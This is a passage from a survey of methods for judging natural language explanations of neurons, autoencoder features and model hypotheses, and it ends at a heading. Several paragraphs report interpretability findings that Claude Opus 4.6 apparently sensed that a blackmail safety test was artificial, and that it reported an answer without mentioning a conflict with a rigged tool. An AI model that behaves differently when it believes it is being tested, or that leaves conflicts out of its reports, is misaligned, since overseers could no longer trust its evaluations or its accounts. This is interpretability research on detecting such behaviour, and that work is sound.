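*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The researchers picked 300 neurons at random from those whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, and looked for two kinds of error. To find text that fits a description but doesn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence with each. To find text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit, they took activating text from a large collection and had GPT-3.5 compare it with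 the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and excluded the ambiguous ones.

On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions fitted 50% of the text that activated the neurons (recall), for an F1 score of 0.56. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and a neuron for four-digit years responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

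Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions do contain information about their neurons. But the correlation between the F1 scores and the original scores was −0.1, so the original scores did not help identify the more accurate descriptions among the 300. Two features of the audit make this result look somewhat worse than it is. All 300 original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak when one quantity hardly varies. The audit also counted any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 had written its descriptions from excerpts with strong activations.

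Even an accurate description of when a neuron is active can be wrong about what the neuron does, because the rest of the network may not use its activation. The researchers therefore tested whether changing neurons' activations changed the model's output. For example, GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran tests like this on tasks such as converting miles to kilometers, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They replaced the activations of more and more neurons at a time, starting with those whose descriptions matched the relevant concept and had the highest scores.

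On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons with descriptions about numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen because their activations followed the concept closely in the test inputs. Using the test inputs to choose neurons is an unfair advantage, but it shows that the network contained neurons with a larger effect and that the descriptions had not helped identify them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no single neuron that changed the output by itself. Part of the failure therefore comes from describing neurons one at a time, which better wording would not fix.

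### How a random sample misses an error

The same work uses an imaginary neuron to explain how a bad description can get a perfect score. The neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". If half the test sentences contain "2000" and the other half contain "2001", the description's precision is 0.50.

Bills and colleagues' score uses ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. The description correctly predicts activity on "2000" in the first five, and it makes a mistake only if an excerpt contains "2001". If a share p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

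1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When p is one in 1,000, the random excerpts have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the error. An even chance of including "2001" would require about 700 random excerpts. Even with that many, if each of the five strong excerpts contains "2000" once, a single mistake would lower the correlation only from 1 to about 0.91.

This calculation leaves out the strongly activating excerpts, and texts about 2000 may well mention 2001 too. If one in ten of those excerpts did, the chance of catching the error would rise to about 41%. The error is hardest to catch when the wrongly included word rarely appears near the word that activates the neuron.

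The choice of excerpts also affects scores for sparse autoencoder features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported much lower scores when descriptions were tested on random fragments alone than on a mixture of random and strongly activating fragments. The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers, so the comparison between methods was more reliable than the scores.

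### Features of networks that have learned nothing

A description can be accurate without being about anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three untrained versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, in one version everywhere and in the other everywhere except the word embeddings. They also gave the trained model random noise in place of each word as a control.

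Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked words. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Among the smallest models, the untrained versions scored relatively low, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer models in which the scores separated trained networks from random ones.

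Descriptions of an untrained network can score well because the network still passes on information about which word it received. Many of its features respond to a single word, such as "papers", "tasks" or "trainers". A description that names the word is true and predicts the feature well, but it doesn't show that the network has learned a concept.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while features in untrained models stayed tied to one or a few. Some features of the trained models responded to many different words and still had descriptions that scored well. An average score hides this difference between trained and untrained models. Other researchers had found that autoencoders recover far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, but Heap and colleagues point out that chess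 may be different. A useful chess concept need not be rare, whereas most words are rare and have a meaning of their own, so text already has the kind of structure that a sparse autoencoder looks for.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but made part of the autoencoder random. They fixed either the directions that represent the features or the patterns that activate them at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

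| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Score of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row counts against treating interventions as the solution, because the partly random autoencoders passed that test too. But these autoencoders had learned a good deal. In versions where the directions could move, they could turn by up to about 37 degrees, and in the others training could adjust the part that was not fixed.

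The researchers also ran a stricter test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they found were mostly the most common ones, so an autoencoder can rebuild activations well while missing most of the features that produced them.

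### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Natural language autoencoders also score a description by how well a second model can reconstruct the original activation from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is right about what the activation does.

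In their example, the first part of a description is that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second model may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words change the rebuilt activation, so the score doesn't measure whether the claim is true.

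Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a feature for Texas that became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer might have stayed the same, which would have refuted the claim that the model reaches it through Texas. A reconstruction score includes no such test. In an idealized case, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would allow equally good reconstructions, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

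Anthropic presented the method to general readers as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld are concerned partly about how people will use these descriptions. They worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of a worrying one as proof that nothing is wrong.

#### What the editing experiments show

The main evidence against this argument is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a model by editing descriptions of its activations, as in the examples of the rhyme about the rabbit and the reward for even numbers. The edits could not have had any effect if the edited words had added nothing to the reconstruction. A description whose explanatory part makes no difference to the score is therefore an extreme case, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge.

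They reply that the edits show only that the words point to different activations. Adding a signal that means even numbers are penalized may work like adding an instruction to the prompt. It could push the model toward odd numbers whether the original activation was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or simply a tendency to give even numbers. The experiments do seem to leave this open, but they provide stronger evidence than a reconstruction score because they tested a prediction about the model's behavior that might have failed. They support the particular descriptions that the researchers edited, and do not show that other descriptions with equally good reconstructions are true.

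The same problem arises with claims that a model suspects it is being tested. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but descriptions of its activations suggested that it considered the scenario artificial. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect it. They compared tests with real conversations, steered the model toward or away from awareness of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Each time, the number of conversations with such descriptions changed as expected.

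Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But it could represent artificial wording or a familiar benchmark format, which also differ between tests and real use. Researchers could separate these possibilities by trying prompts that look artificial but are clearly not tests.

In the experiment that deleted statements from descriptions, false statements related to the text also mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right activation instead of truth. However, a related false statement is often partly true. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean historical source is still right that the text is about Korean history. The experiment covered only statements about the text, so it provides no direct evidence about claims of what the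 model is planning or why.

#### A direct test with false descriptions

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well reconstruction separates true descriptions from false ones. The test used a published autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with activations from 40 real conversations. For each conversation, Denamganaï compared the original description with others to see which produced a rebuilt activation closer to the real one.

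The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons with a version of itself containing one false claim. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, and guessing would give 50%. In one false version, the user asked about copyright instead of trademark. The average effect of different changes on the reconstruction shows why these versions were so hard to reject.

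| Change to the description | Increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| One false claim, with nearly the same wording | 0.06 degrees |
| The same claims in slightly different words | 1.78 degrees |
| A description of another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

A true description in new words therefore did more damage than a false one in nearly the same words. The results fit Šekrst and Geld's argument closely, but they come from one small autoencoder and only 35 conversations with usable false versions. Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, but natural language autoencoders often get details wrong, so both versions may have been false in some comparisons. The activation may also not have contained the changed detail, in which case no description of it could have settled the question. Every false claim was about the conversation, so the test didn't cover claims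 about the model's plans.

More training on reconstruction may not fix this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured whether descriptions could be used to reveal knowledge a model had not stated, detect that a hint had misled it, or catch it making something up. Every measure improved early in training, but further training could make some of them worse. They also developed extensions, such as using activations from several layers and positions, that improved these results and reduced the number of false claims.

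### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Replacing the predictive score with a test of faithfulness raises the question of which test to use. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They study explanations that select the important parts of an input or give each part a number for its importance. Let s(x) be the score that the model gives its answer for input x, and R the words that an explanation selects. Two of the tests are

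sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the words in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the words in R)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected words are enough to support the answer. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the answer depends on those words.

Suppose a model flags restaurant reviews that contain "food poisoning" or "undercooked chicken". It gives a score of 0.95 when at least one phrase is complete and 0.10 otherwise. For a review that contains both phrases, one explanation selects the words "food" and "poisoning", and another selects "food" and "chicken".

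| Selected words | Score with only these words | Score without these words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food, poisoning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| food, chicken | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The first explanation scores higher on sufficiency because "food poisoning" is enough for a flag. The second scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing "food" and "chicken" breaks both phrases, while removing the first explanation's words leaves "undercooked chicken" intact. However, few people would call "food" and "chicken" the reason for the flag.

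A third test, infidelity, applies to explanations that assign numbers. It changes the input in many ways and averages the squared difference between the change in score that the explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

An explanation can identify the most important words and still do badly on this test if its numbers are wrong.

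Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these tests is the single correct test, because it is unclear exactly what an explanation implies about the model. The choice of test should depend on how the explanation will be used. For example, lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The rule is meant to discourage discrimination and to help people understand where their applications fell short, and both purposes affect what an accurate reason has to show.

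Free-text descriptions are just as ambiguous, though the proof does not cover them. "Mentions food poisoning" could mean that such a mention is enough for a flag, that the model never flags a review without one, or both. Adding a mention to a harmless review tests the first claim, and removing one from a flagged review tests whether that flag depended on it. A description could pass one test and fail the other, so researchers need to state which claim they tested.

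### Tests that can expose a false description

Prediction can still provide evidence of faithfulness. A false description often scores well because, in the available text, it nearly always makes the same predictions as the true one. Researchers can write new text for which the predictions differ. For example, if a model might be responding to either food poisoning or anger, they can test it on four short reviews: a calm one and an angry one that mention food poisoning, and a calm one and an angry one that don't. The two explanations might agree on thousands of Yelp reviews, but they make different predictions for the calm review that mentions food poisoning and the angry one that doesn't.

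The neuron audit used newly written text this way and found errors that the original scores had not revealed. Antonello and colleagues did the same for the brain, writing stories from their descriptions and scanning people as they read them. Editing existing text can be even more informative because most of the text stays the same. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues needed only ten messages, with and without links, to get good evidence about the spam classifier.

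Independent methods can also confirm a description of what happens inside a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before the tool ran and relied on that. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

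Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. Researchers would change the part of a description about what an activation does and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for that part, and they would mark it as unverified. If it does, they would use the difference to steer the model and check whether its behavior changes as the description predicts. This would take fairly few resources, but it has the same weakness as the original editing experiments, because a successful edit may fit several accounts of what the activation represents. As a complement, Denamganaï suggests evaluating descriptions against equally detailed false alternatives and rewarding autoencoders for telling them apart.

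These tests expose different errors.

| Type of test | Errors it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on existing text | Errors that are common in that text | Rare errors, and false causes that occur together with the true one |
| Prediction on newly written text | Descriptions that are too broad, or that name something that only goes along with the cause | A true cause that the writer includes without noticing |
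| Changing one thing in a text | Dependence on something the description does not mention | Effects that appear only in other texts, or that come from unnatural wording |
| Rebuilding an activation | Descriptions of the wrong activation | A single false claim in an otherwise good description |
| Changing an activation inside the model | Claims about parts that the model does not use | Differences between accounts that predict the same change |

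The claims that matter most to safety are the hardest to test. If researchers have trained a model to have a hidden goal, they can compare a description with the goal they planted. For a model in public use, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Šekrst and Geld therefore want stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. An untested description may be good enough to suggest where to look next, but in a safety audit it should first pass an intervention test.

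### Formulas and programs

Writing the rule as a formula or program removes doubts about its wording, but agreement with a model's outputs does not reveal how the model works. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer for every n, so it would get a perfect score as a description of the program's outputs, even though the program never multiplies or divides. An intervention that skips the program's fifth addition would lower its answer by the number it would have added, but the formula has no corresponding step to skip.

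Šekrst and Geld make the same point about the readable substitutes that researchers build for parts of language models. If researchers judge a substitute only by its outputs, any two mechanisms with the same outputs will look equally faithful. The Texas feature belonged to a substitute trained to imitate the original model. The Dallas experiment only partly reduced the problem, because the features belonged to the substitute, but it was the original model's answer that changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

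The formula for the sum is a complete answer for someone who only wants to know which output follows from which input. With a neural network, however, researchers can usually check agreement on only a small share of possible inputs. A program that matches the network on every input they check may still differ from it on others, or after further training changes the network.

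## How much of a learned pattern fits into sentences

A description can be faithful and still leave out most of what a model has learned. "Mentions food poisoning" might correctly state one of a model's reasons for flagging restaurant reviews but omit dozens of others. Researchers can measure how much is missing by checking how much predictive power they lose when they replace the model with sentences. They can also count how many of the true rules the sentences recover, but only when they know those rules, usually because they planted them.

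A sentence can help predict a label without matching the rule behind it. When Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on Wikipedia articles, they increased the number of planted topics from 5 to 15, along with the number of sentences. The sentences' average F1 score against the true topics fell from 0.58 to 0.47, but together they predicted the label just as well, with an AUC of 0.84 both times. One of the sentences, for example, was about New York state highways, while the true topic covered roads throughout the northeastern United States.

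### Where the predictive power is lost

To find out where their method loses information, Movva and colleagues predicted the label at four stages, fitting a linear or logistic model each time. They used the text embeddings, then all the autoencoder's features, then only the 20 most predictive features, and finally a verifier's yes-or-no answers for the 20 sentences that name those features.

| | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress |
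|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 288 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Loss from embeddings to all features | 0.08 AUC, the largest | Small | None |
| Loss from all features to 20 | Smaller | Small | The only loss |
| Loss from 20 features to 20 sentences | Smaller | 0.06 R², the largest | None |
| Score with 20 sentences | AUC 0.69 | R² 0.76 | AUC 0.70 |

On headlines, most of the loss occurred before a language model named the features. The features left out some of the useful information in the embeddings, and better wording cannot restore it. A larger autoencoder did not help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines to learn from.

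On speeches, naming the features did not lower the AUC, which was still 0.70 even when the researchers used GPT-4o's first proposed name for each feature without checking it. The drop in AUC came from keeping only 20 of 4,096 features, which suggests that the speeches contain more than 20 distinct patterns.

Putting the features into words was the main problem only for reviews. There, the 20 features explained about 82% of the variation in star ratings, and the sentences describing them explained 76%. Movva and colleagues suggest three possible causes but did not separate them.

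One possible cause of the loss is poor wording, since the worst names for the same kind of features explained only 61%. But choosing the best of ten names gave the same 76% as choosing the best of three, so picking more carefully among GPT-4o's suggestions would probably not recover much of the loss. Another possible cause is that the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, may have mislabeled some reviews.

Finally, a feature has degrees, while a sentence is either true or false of a review. Suppose a feature measures how strongly a review complains about waiting, from 0 to 3. Each level is equally common, and the rating falls steadily from four stars at level 0 to one star at level 3. The feature then explains all the variation in ratings, but no single sentence does, because it can only sort the reviews into two groups.

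| Sentences used | Levels where true | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| "Mentions a wait" | 1, 2 and 3 | 60% |
| "Complains about a long wait" | 2 and 3 | 80% |
| Both | | 90% |

The wording here is fine, and the verifier makes no mistakes. Researchers could check for this cause by asking the verifier for a rating instead of a yes or no. They could check for verifier errors by having people judge a sample of the reviews.

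*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result from seven datasets that record which of two chatbot answers people preferred. A small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the predictive signal.

### Comparison with fine-tuned models

The four-stage measurement starts from what a simple model can learn from embeddings. A model fine-tuned for the task may learn more, in which case the sentences leave out more than the table shows.

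In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared written hypotheses with a fine-tuned model on seven real tasks, such as recognizing fake hotel reviews. The fine-tuned model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, was right 84.7% of the time on texts from the same sources as its training data. The best set of hypotheses, which drew on both the data and published research, reached 76.0%. On texts from other sources, however, the hypotheses did slightly better than the fine-tuned model.

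The fine-tuned model had therefore probably learned some patterns specific to its training sources. Leaving them out of the sentences matters little to someone studying fake reviews in general, but a description of the model would be incomplete without them because they are part of its decision rule.

The gap sometimes remains on unfamiliar texts. Sengupta and colleagues compared ExperiGen's hypotheses with models that other researchers had built for particular tasks. Each task is a choice between two items, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

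| Task | GPT-4o without hypotheses | With ExperiGen's hypotheses | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More persuasive tweet, similar data | 60.5% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| More persuasive tweet, different data | 56.4% | 66.1% | 77.3% |
| More memorable image | 51.6% | 60.1% | 75.0% |
| Page layout made by AI | 84.8% | 88.0% | 87.2% |

For tweets, the specialized model still outperformed the hypotheses by 11 percentage points on different data, so it had learned something general that they missed. For images, the hypotheses closed only about 40% of the gap between guessing and the specialized model's performance. These gaps remained even though ExperiGen found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods.

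On page layouts, the hypotheses did as well as the specialized model. But GPT-4o was already right 84.8% of the time without them, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the pattern the sentences contain. When a language model makes predictions with hypotheses in its prompt, it can also use what it learned in training. Movva and colleagues limit this problem by giving their final model only the yes-or-no answers.

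### How many planted rules the sentences recover

HypoBench also includes artificial tasks with planted rules, such as "students with an A in math will be admitted". Its main score multiplies the share of relevant variables a method finds by how correctly the method states their relationship to the outcome. If the true rule requires an A in math and two publications, a hypothesis that mentions only the A gets half credit for the relationship.

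Liu and colleagues tested HypoGeniC, the method that keeps a bank of hypotheses, with four language models. On the easiest tasks, with one relevant variable and no errors in the data, the best model recovered 93.8% of the rules. Recovery fell as the number of relevant variables grew. Rules that combined two variables caused little difficulty, and two of the models did better on them than on rules with one variable. With deeper combinations, the best model recovered only 38.8%. Adding wrong labels or irrelevant variables lowered recovery to about 40% for the model that had reached 93.8%.

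Deeper rules are harder partly because they leave fewer examples of each case. The college admission datasets have about 300 examples each, and a rule with four levels of yes-or-no conditions can divide them into 16 groups, with fewer than 20 students per group on average. A language model that reads a few examples at a time may see none from some groups.

Across all the artificial tasks, HypoGeniC found 93% to 98% of the relevant variables but scored only 43% to 48% for stating the relationships. The first figure is generous because a hypothesis about several variables counted as a match if it shared any of them with the true rule. Even so, the methods were much better at finding the relevant variables than at working out the relationships.

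#### Rules in large tables

The same weakness appears in OpenHypBench, the collection of artificial tables in *Searching for What Matters* (October 2026). HypAgent found a relevant variable for 85% of the 351 planted rules but recovered only 51% of the rules. Most of its failures came after it had found a relevant variable. It stated the wrong form of relationship for 87 rules and the wrong size of effect for another 32, and it overlooked the variable for 53. It would have recovered about 60% if the size of the effect did not have to be right.

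The systems did best on rules about a quantity calculated from other variables, and the better systems recovered 58% to 84% of these. The systems had the most trouble with thresholds, rules that apply only to a particular group, and Simpson's reversals, in which a relationship changes direction when the data is divided into groups.

For example, suppose a company emails 1,000 of its 2,000 customers, and 800 of those emailed are new, compared with 200 of the rest. The email is followed by fewer departures among both new customers (40% leave, compared with 50% of those not emailed) and long-standing ones (5%, compared with 10%). Overall, though, 33% of emailed customers leave, compared with 18% of the others, because new customers are more likely to leave and most of them got the email. A system that uses only the totals will write that the email is followed by more departures, which is wrong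 for both new and long-standing customers.

HypAgent's F1 score rose from 0.47 with five planted rules to about 0.63 with 50, but it fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when the number of variables doubled from 50 to 100. In HypoBench, recovery fell as relevant variables were added, but in its admission task each new relevant variable also made the input longer, so the test could not separate the two effects. Another difference is that HypAgent removes the variation it has already explained, which makes the remaining rules easier to see.

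All the systems that used a language model in this comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

#### Mechanisms from scientific papers

*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MechHypoBench, which tests whether an agent can explain how an outcome arises. The researchers took mechanisms, such as molecules gradually blocking the surface of a catalyst, from papers in 14 scientific fields and used them to generate outcomes for real datasets from other sources. They also replaced the specialist terms so that agents could not simply remember the original papers.

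An agent analyzes part of the data and writes a hypothesis in its own words. A separate language model reads only that hypothesis and predicts whether the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The score is the share of correct predictions. For comparison, the researchers also scored predictions made with the true mechanism, with a mismatched one and with none.

| What the separate model reads | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
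|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Hypothesis from the best agent | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The best agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. On easy tasks, its hypotheses covered about half the distance from a mismatched mechanism to the true one stated in words, but on hard tasks they covered only a quarter.

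The results are not broken down by type of rule, but the agents had difficulty with hard tasks, defined as those where a simple model that considers each factor separately gets at least six of ten predictions wrong. In most of these tasks, the effect of one factor depends on another. For instance, a higher concentration might speed up a reaction on a fresh catalyst but not on a used one.

Some of the shortfall comes from missing valid answers. Depending on the agent and its settings, agents failed to give a valid answer within the limits of the test on 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, and Xie and colleagues scored these as if the agent had written nothing. The agents also overlooked evidence. On a sample of 40 tasks, two agents scored 10 percentage points higher when given summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions, although the summaries contained no new data. Keeping organized notes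 of their own findings raised their scores by only about two points.

#### When several rules fit the data

Sometimes several rules fit the data, and a complete answer has to list them all. *HypoSpace* (2025) tests whether models can do this, using problems for which the researchers could work out the full list. Leading models usually proposed valid hypotheses, but they repeated themselves and found a smaller share of the list as it grew.

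A model that strongly favors a few answers wastes many of its suggestions on repeats. Suppose ten hypotheses fit the data, and a language model suggests two of them 90% of the time and each of the other eight 1.25% of the time. After 50 suggestions, each of those eight has a 53% chance of not having appeared. On average, the model finds fewer than six of the ten, even though every suggestion is valid.

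The problem is smaller when the list is short. On a small set of real genetic data, GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered every hypothesis that fit the data, while GPT-4o recovered none.

### What formulas keep and what they omit

The first two rows of the MechHypoBench table measure how much is lost when people put a known mechanism into words. Leaving out the equations and numbers reduced the score by 9 percentage points on easy tasks and 15 on hard ones. Readers often cannot tell from words alone which of two opposing effects is larger. If heat speeds up a reaction but also damages the catalyst, for example, they need numbers to predict whether ten more degrees will help.

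The version with equations also contained more information than the English version, so the result is not quite a comparison between English and symbols. It is mainly a reason to include numbers in a description, which can also be done in English, as in "more than 47 days since the last purchase".

Completeness is also easier to measure for a formula than for sentences. A computer can apply a formula to every example and calculate the remaining error exactly, whereas sentences need a verifier, whose mistakes may account for some of the apparent gap. A short formula may still omit a great deal. For example, the solver that Yang and colleagues used to learn logical rules will leave out a real condition if including it would add five to the size of the program and correct only three mistakes.

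The speeches in Congress show the same trade-off. Counting fixed phrases is exact, but it predicted a speaker's party less well than 20 sentences did (an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.70). In Movva and colleagues' larger run, 28 of the 33 significant hypotheses remained significant after the researchers controlled for the phrase counts. The sentences captured something the phrases missed, probably because a party can express the same position in many different words.

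Methods that search for statistical relationships without a language model also did badly on OpenHypBench, each recovering at most 5% of the rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the benchmark required each rule's conditions and the size of its effect, which these methods were not designed to state in full.

### Whether more sentences close the gap

Adding sentences helps only if the missing information can still be named. It should help with speeches, where the limit of 20 features caused the whole loss, but it would help much less with headlines, where the largest loss had already occurred in the autoencoder.

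Even when adding more sentences helps, the returns diminish. On speeches, increasing the number of hypotheses from 20 to 100 raised the number of significant ones only from 15 to 33, though testing 100 at once also requires a stricter significance threshold. If each new sentence explained a tenth of what the earlier ones left unexplained, the first 20 would explain 88% of the pattern, but reaching 99% would take 44.

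A longer list may also contain more mistakes. On OpenHypBench, one method had a language model write hypotheses about the variables most useful for prediction. This method recovered 40% of the rules, slightly more than Claude Code's 39%, but only 20% of its proposals were correct, compared with 31% of Claude Code's.

Interactions make the list grow much faster. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and any of these combinations might have an effect that the separate sentences do not reveal. If many of them matter, as they may in a large neural network, a list that covers them all will be too long for anyone to use.

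Longer descriptions have not fully captured what happens inside language models either. Natural language autoencoders can write up to about 500 tokens about a single activation and still leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. SASC's descriptions are much shorter, and their scores fell in the deeper layers of BERT.

A list with one sentence for every training example could reproduce every label but explain nothing, because it would not apply to any new case. A shorter list can fail in a similar way if its sentences mostly repeat one another or each cover only a few exceptions. Movva and colleagues' significance test reduces this risk, because a sentence passes only if it adds to what the others predict, but the size of the improvement also matters.

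The right length for a list also depends on who will use it. A restaurant owner may want only the five most common complaints. Someone checking a model for dangerous behavior may most need the rare exceptions, which a short list drops first because they add little to the average score.

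## Whether the description comes from the data or from the model that wrote it

A language model could write a fairly good list of common complaints about restaurants without reading any reviews. It would probably mention rude staff, slow service and cold food, which would help predict star ratings because they apply to restaurants in general. A good score therefore doesn't show that the proposer learned anything from the data.

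The problem is more serious when the description is supposed to be about a model, because the model may have learned something unusual. A proposer that relied on general knowledge of spam might describe a spam filter as flagging offers of money. That description could match most of the filter's decisions even if the filter responded to hyperlinks instead.

### Writing hypotheses without examples

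*On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, from December 2024, measured how much labeled examples contribute to a model's hypotheses. GPT-4o wrote hypotheses for five tasks, such as recognizing genuine hotel reviews, funny Reddit posts and pneumonia in chest X-rays. The paper tested three methods, each with and without labeled examples in the prompt. In the first, GPT-4o wrote its hypotheses in one step. In the second, it revised them three times after seeing how accurate they were on labeled data. The third was HypoGeniC, which normally writes new hypotheses to explain its mistakes. The table shows the average accuracy of a single hypothesis.

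| Method | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 62.7% | 62.1% |
| Revision after ranking | 66.7% | 66.8% |
| HypoGeniC | 63.0% | 63.8% |

Putting examples in the prompt made almost no difference. Even without them, the second method, which used labeled data to rank the hypotheses, was almost five points more accurate than writing hypotheses in one step. GPT-4o's hypotheses came mostly from what it had learned in training, and the data helped to choose among them.

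The researchers also reversed the labels of the examples, so that genuine reviews appeared as fake and fake ones as genuine. The average accuracy of the one-step method fell only from 62.7% to 60.0%. It would have fallen to about 37% if GPT-4o had followed the reversed labels as closely as the correct ones. In another test, GPT-4o had to describe what six supposedly positive reviews had in common, although up to five of them were negative. Even with five negative reviews, it usually described positive sentiment and cited the one positive review as support.

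These results come from an older model, familiar tasks and rules that were not very accurate. Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit from data when they tested four other models in HypoBench. On texts from new sources, hypotheses that the models wrote without data were 62% to 63% accurate, while HypoGeniC's were 70% to 78%. Part of this gain may come from ranking, since the hypotheses written without data were not ranked. But adding examples to a single prompt also improved accuracy by 4 to 11 points for three of the models, and reduced it by one point for the fourth. HypoBench includes tasks such as predicting retweets and citations, where general knowledge may be less useful.

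Planted rules do not solve the problem if they are easy to guess. Without any data, all four models recovered more than half of the simplest rules in HypoBench's college admission and shoe sales tasks, but less than 20% in the election and personality tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore inverted the admission rules, so that students with an F in math got in instead of those with an A. Three of the four models still found these rules when they were simple, but average recovery fell below 15% as the rules became more complex.

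### Removing or reversing the evidence

More recent agents can analyze a whole dataset with code, but they may still rely on prior knowledge. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents on 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, the researchers made one version of the data with the evidence for the answer removed and another with the evidence changed to support a different answer. They checked every change with a statistical test chosen in advance.

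Agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also changed or qualified it when the evidence was missing, and gave the new correct answer when the evidence was reversed. By this standard, accuracy was 41%.

In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still chose it, because it had ruled out the other options. An agent can eliminate answers this way only when it has a fixed list, so the test may exaggerate the problem for agents that write their own hypotheses. Hiding the gene names gave more direct evidence that prior knowledge was interfering. On ten questions, it raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%.

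### What 100 measurements add

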